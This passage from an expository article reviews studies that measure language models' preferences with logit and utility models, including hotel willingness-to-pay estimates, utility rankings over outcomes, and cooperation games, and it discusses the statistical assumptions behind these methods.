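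Adding a third portfolio, worse than the other two in both return and risk, also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Under the softmax formula, the odds between two answers depend only on their own logits, but adding an option changes the prompt and therefore the logits. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into a 94–6 choice. Comparing questions with the same number of options avoids part of this problem, because any effect of the extra option that is constant across those questions cancels.

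To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a known β. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 from new questions. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the estimate. The estimates are still close enough for most purposes. Because the training pushed the logits towards the formula, the result shows that the estimator works when the formula is right, but not that ordinary models follow the formula.

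### What models would pay for a hotel room

Reusens and colleagues asked language models to choose between hotel rooms for a user. They combined six amenities and five prices into 480 rooms and paired these at random to create 240 dilemmas. They fitted a multinomial logit to the choices and divided the weight on each amenity by the weight on price, which gives the amount the language model would pay for that amenity. The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars, with those from an earlier study of hotel guests.

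| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

The main experiments used a temperature of zero, so there was no sampling noise. The noise term in the fitted model represents whatever makes the weights fit some dilemmas worse than others. Reusens and colleagues describe this noise as normally distributed, although the logit formula implies Gumbel noise, and there is no particular reason to expect either distribution.

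We can still learn something from each choice without assuming a shape for the noise distribution. If a model pays HK$800 more for a room that differs only in having club access, then club access is worth at least HK$800 to it, provided that the order of the rooms did not decide the choice. But prices ranged only from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no choice between rooms that otherwise differed only in club access could show that it is worth more than HK$1,600. Llama's estimate of HK$1,874 exceeds that limit, so it must come from the logit formula or from dilemmas in which other amenities also differed.

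The problem is much worse in a version of the experiment where the user's employer paid for everything on a business trip. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, 58 times the largest price difference in the data. The method divides by the weight on price, so it produces estimates like this when that weight is close to zero. The choices support the conclusion that price hardly mattered, but they don't support the figure.

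In another version, the user was a student on a tight budget, and Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Reusens and colleagues could not fit a logit model to these choices, because making the weight on price larger always improves the fit. The inequalities still work, because every refusal of a more expensive room puts an upper limit on what the model would pay for that room's extra amenities. For example, if it refused to pay an extra HK$400 for a better view and free cancellation, the two together are worth at most HK$400 to it.

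The estimates also depended on how the prompt described the amenities. When the prompt mentioned the club but left out its breakfast and evening cocktails, the estimated value of access roughly halved. A longer description of the harbour view nearly doubled its estimated value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. These changes may be reasonable if the description gives new information, but some of the added text was little more than advertising. A seller could exploit this sensitivity, and an observer who records only whether a room has a view would miss it.

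Reversing the order of the rooms changed some estimates considerably. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193. In both orders, all three models valued club access more than the view.

Some results of this kind would hold for any noise distribution because they concern only observed shares. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites two from Allouah and colleagues: AI shoppers can concentrate their purchases on a few products, and a model update can substantially change products' market shares. The second result means that a tester should treat each version of a model as a new chooser.

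### Whether measured preferences motivate a model

Other researchers have measured preferences over much larger outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility, a numerical value, to each outcome using a Thurstonian model, which assumes normal noise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that work of this kind found consistent preferences that developers had not intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

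Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: policies, and saved lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. They set the temperature to zero and asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

This accuracy supports the ranking of the outcomes but not the assumption of normal noise. A prediction is correct whenever the chosen outcome has the higher utility, so any set of utilities in the same order would score equally well. The sizes of the differences in utility are much less certain. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, its choices among the three do not show which difference is larger.

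A tester can estimate how many lives in group B a model would trade for one life in group A by asking it to choose between them. If the model would save one person from A over five from B, but ten from B over one from A, the exchange rate is between five and ten. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, as long as each preference holds regardless of which option is listed first.

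Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferred outcomes motivate the models. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the written work without seeing the promised outcome.

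| Version expected to produce better work | Share of comparisons it won, without ties |
|---|---|
| Promise of a highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |

The first result is close to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other two show that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models did respond to some promised outcomes. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work produced when no outcome was promised.

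These conclusions do not depend on the noise being normal, since the experiment used only the top and bottom thirds of each ranking. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger differences in utility did not lead to larger differences in quality. That analysis is less secure, because the sizes of the utility differences depend on the assumed noise.

An observer can therefore predict a model's choices between outcomes very well and still know little about how hard it will work for those outcomes. But the experiment did not include the most capable models, and the models tested may not have believed in the sponsor. Measured preferences may affect other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

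### Preferences in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a similar gap between simple choices and more complex behaviour. Three models played games of one to five rounds with a partner that followed a fixed rule disclosed in the prompt. In one game, each player receives ten tokens per round and can contribute some of them to a common project. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.

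The inferred reward has weights on money, inequality between the players and an environmental outcome. Another parameter gives the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. Abels and colleagues estimated all of these together with a decision rule that allows for mistakes. The model usually follows a softmax rule, but sometimes it looks only one round ahead, repeats its last action or picks an action at random.

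They also estimated the same preferences from 15 choice tasks without repeated interaction, ten established and five of their own design. For all three models, the estimated weight on the partner's money was about equal to the weight on the model's own money in these tasks, but close to zero in the games. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round of the games than the preferences estimated from the 15 tasks predicted. Planning for later rounds cannot explain this, because there were none.

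To test whether the method could detect known priorities, Abels and colleagues gave the models instructions with 23 different sets of intended weights. The correlations between the estimated and intended weights were between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, an intended weight of 1, the estimated weight averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. A low estimate could mean that the model did not follow the instruction, or that the assumed reward or decision rule did not fit that game.

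Allowing for mistakes improved predictions of new choices, which is evidence that a model of both preferences and decision-making describes behaviour better. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this does not uniquely separate the two. For instance, a low contribution could come from little concern for the partner or from a failure to look ahead. This is a practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

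The sizes of the weights depend on the softmax rule and the other assumptions about mistakes. The contrast between the simple tasks and the games probably depends less on these assumptions, since in the contribution game two of the models kept high earnings for themselves and left their partners with little. But a general preference for small numbers, which the decision rule does not include, would produce the same behaviour as selfishness.

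None of these studies uses moment inequalities, but they would work well with a modified version of this game. Suppose two final rounds are identical except that a contributed token is worth more to the partner in the second. If the model cares only about its own earnings, the increase does not change how much it values any option, so its choice shares should stay the same. If it also cares about the partner's earnings, but not about inequality or the environment, the increase adds more value to larger contributions. By the ranking inequalities, the share of choices at or above any given contribution then cannot fall. Any constant preference for small numbers would cancel out, and the test would not depend on the softmax rule. Abels and colleagues repeated some of their scenarios ten times, which is far too few to compare eleven possible contributions, but a tester could repeat two scenarios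 thousands of times.
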